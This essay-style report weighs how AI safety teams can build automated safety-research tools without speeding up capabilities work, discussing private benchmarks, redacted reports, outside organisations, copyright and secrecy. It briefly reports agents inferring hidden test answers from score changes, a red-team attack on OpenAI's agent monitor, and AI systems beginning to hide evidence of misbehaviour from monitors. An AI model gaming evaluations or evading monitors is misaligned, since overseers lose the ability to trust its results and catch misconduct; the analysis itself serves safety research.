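If capabilities staff can't see a test's tasks and answers, they can't train on them, and the answers are less likely to leak into training data as they did with SWE-bench Verified. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post suggested keeping part of each test private and comparing scores on the public and private tasks. Suppose a model passes 80% of a test's 400 public tasks but only 60% of its 100 private ones. That gap is nearly four times what chance would typically produce, so either the model was trained on the public tasks or the private ones are harder. With so few private tasks, a gap of five points could easily be due to chance.

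Capabilities staff can still hill-climb on a private test if they can submit new versions of a model as often as they like. In Anthropic's April study, the agents never saw the answers, but some worked them out from changes in their scores. The safety team would have to limit submissions or report only whether a model had passed a threshold.

Private tests are also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the company's own AI research tests, so most readers had to rely on Anthropic's summary. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether the company was right to leave it out of the report.

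### Withholding code and findings

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November 2026 assessment, which had been about 100 pages long. This is the clearest example of a company withholding research because it might speed up others.

Anthropic and METR had agreed the terms in advance. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's summary, explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they hid.

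Outside readers therefore learned METR's conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. That reliance mattered more because much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The redactions also limited how precisely METR could state its estimates of the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether progress will keep accelerating. He would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

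Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he called this a trade-off and said he thought the company had made the right decision, but that it was still weighing the pros and cons. Since the evidence was also commercially sensitive, outsiders can't tell how much of it Anthropic would have published if safety had been the only concern. Safety teams elsewhere also lose useful information, because a team estimating how much its own tool would speed up AI progress would want to know which uses of AI had helped Anthropic most.

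Redactions can do less harm when an outside reviewer can judge them. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR found that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the published version marked them accurately.

A safety team could also delay a release until similar software is public. The release would then give other companies little they didn't already have, but safety researchers elsewhere would go without the tool until then. In the earlier example, a six-month delay would lose the extra 2.5 researcher-years of work that ten outside researchers did with the tool in six months.

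A safety team can keep its plans private even before it writes any code. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post had written a proposal for a start-up to automate safety research but kept it from the public because others might use the ideas to advance capabilities. The commenter shared more detailed plans privately and offered them to readers who asked. The commenter also complained about a lack of funding for such work, and funding is harder to raise for plans that few people have read.

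### Working in a separate organisation

Other comments on the post discussed building the tools outside the AI companies. One liked the idea of an organisation that could automate alignment research without "a frontier model end-to-end RL team down the hall". Such an organisation could also work with many independent researchers, whereas AI companies might have little interest in automating other people's projects.

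Another commenter objected that this work needs frontier models and a lot of compute and tooling, so people who want to do it might be better off joining a company's safety team first. The reply was that grantmakers, governments and cloud providers could supply several million dollars' worth of compute, and that outsiders get access to frontier models early enough. On this view, the bottleneck was the software needed to use the models well, which could take more than two years to set up. Two years now looks too long for the general parts of that software, since Anthropic's agents did better with fewer instructions and much of the necessary software is public.

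Compute is a harder problem. Hobbhahn suggests starting small organisations with about $2.5 million apiece, each devoted to automating one safety idea. The money would cover $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for compute for experiments, and $400,000 for a series of runs, each costing twice as much as the one before, up to $200,000. If larger runs reliably produced more safety, the funder would pay for still larger ones. Otherwise, it could shut the organisation down. The $1.1 million would cover more than twenty runs like the August study's week-long experiments on larger open models, excluding model fees. But the whole compute budget of $1.5 million is a twentieth of the lowest estimate for Shlegeris's ten employees, $30 million a year.

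An outside organisation can become much larger than this. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. It takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they give it access to models and free tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Some companies let outsiders work inside temporarily. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

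All this access depends on the companies' consent, and an unconcerned company has less reason to give it. An outside organisation must also protect its own secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

Separation also doesn't limit reuse if the organisation then publishes everything. METR (2026) released its own platform, Hawk, as open source, so capabilities researchers can use it too. To limit reuse, an outside group would have to keep its software private and share only the results. The best solution in the August experiment on Claude Opus 4.8 used about 2,400 training examples. An outside group could give a company's safety staff a dataset of that size without sharing the pipeline that found it.

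However, a method that works on models available outside the company may fail on the company's own, much as one of the agents' ideas produced no clear gain on Sonnet 4. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* also thought an irresponsible company might be sceptical of research done elsewhere. Staff inside would still have to test each result and persuade someone to use it.

### Building nothing general

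If a safety team builds no general tools, capabilities staff will have none to reuse, but the team in the ten-person example would give up 2.5 researcher-years of extra work.

The later loss could be larger. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes an estimate by Greenblatt, who imagined AI making work three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another. He thought safety researchers might lose half the benefit to integration delays, the burden of safety measures and the difficulty of speeding up safety work in particular, but would still gain about six additional years' worth of work. A team with no experience of using research agents would probably lose more than half the benefit.

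But the team can prepare without building an agent. The same article suggests postponing some engineering-heavy projects until agents can carry out detailed plans for them. Hobbhahn recommends writing down well-defined projects in advance, with measures of success that are hard to game. A plan for comparing twenty kinds of monitor is of little use to someone training a larger model, and the team can give it to the company's agents once those agents are good enough. Hobbhahn expects that AI systems as good as top safety researchers will make almost all of today's preparation obsolete. General software will probably become obsolete first, because many other people are trying to improve it.

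One argument against holding back a better scaffold is that a company that discovers it later will use it with a stronger model, so capability may jump more suddenly. That would require nobody else to discover it in the meantime, which is unlikely with so much commercial work on agents.

### Ownership and access

At an unconcerned company, the team starts with little control over its tools because it doesn't own them. In the United States, software that employees write as part of their jobs is normally a "work made for hire". The U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire* explains that the law treats the employer as both the author and the first owner of such work. Under the U.S. Code's *Ownership of copyright* (2001), the employer owns all the rights unless both sides have expressly agreed otherwise in a document they both signed.

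The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applies the same rule. In 2025 it decided that the writings of a church's founder and leader were not works made for hire, because they did not come from an ordinary, hierarchical employment relationship. An engineer on a company's safety team would have trouble making that argument. According to O'Reilly's *Works Made for Hire*, part of a book on open-source licensing, employers in most countries own the work their employees create as part of their jobs and decide what to do with it.

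The ten employees therefore can't license their agent for safety research only, publish it without permission or take it with them when they leave. They could ask the company to sign an agreement before they start, but a company that doesn't share their worry has little reason to limit how it uses software it is paying for.

The company's access settings, not copyright, determine who can open the files, and managers can change those settings. Obscurity may not help much either. If a company's agents can search its code, as OpenAI's reviewer can, an engineer could ask one whether a tool for running experiments already exists, and it might find the safety team's.

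Withholding code from the public does not stop reuse inside the company. An unconcerned company may keep the code from its rivals for commercial reasons while its own capabilities staff use it freely. It may also withhold findings that the safety team wants to release. A commenter on Shlegeris's post worried that a very irresponsible developer would block publication of evidence that its models were dangerous, or try to prevent the research altogether.

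If a separate organisation builds the research pipeline, the company has no automatic right to it, because the company's employees didn't write the software. The safety team can then import a finished safeguard without bringing in the pipeline that produced it.

### Barriers between teams

Capabilities staff may never hear about a tool, even if nobody keeps it secret. In the comments on Shlegeris's post, Shah said that information flows poorly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people, and expected most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to agree. If a safety team doesn't advertise its agent, the chance that capabilities staff adopt it might therefore be lower than the 50% in the earlier example.

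The same barriers make safety work harder. Another commenter pointed out that if a company isolates its teams, safety staff can't audit risky projects themselves and have to find someone on each project to do it. Such a barrier would have stopped OpenAI's code reviewer from helping capabilities researchers, but also from reaching the code it was meant to check. The safety team does better to restrict each tool separately, because a research agent can stay in the team's own repository while a monitor has to connect to other people's systems.

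### Secrecy and trust

Hiding a useful tool is much riskier than not advertising it. If colleagues discovered that the safety team had hidden software that could have saved them months of work, managers would have a good reason to stop tolerating the team and to avoid hiring anyone who shared its worries.

In the earlier example, the expected harm from capabilities staff using the tool is 1.4 researcher-years. Suppose secrecy would prevent all of it, and dangerous capabilities are two years away. With the tool, the ten safety researchers would do about 30 researcher-years of work in that time. Unless they could work just as usefully elsewhere, a 5% chance that the company would immediately dismiss them for keeping the tool secret would mean an expected loss of about 1.5 researcher-years, more than secrecy would save.

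The team can be open about some restrictions. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical, because the systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. A model that could read a monitor's instructions or a set of audit scenarios might learn how to avoid being caught. Even an unconcerned company might limit access for this reason, since it also wants to know when its agents break things or cheat.

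Such a reason is harder to find for a general research agent. If a manager asked why other researchers couldn't use it, an honest team would have to say that it didn't want the company's AI to improve faster. The team can avoid that conversation only by not building the agent.
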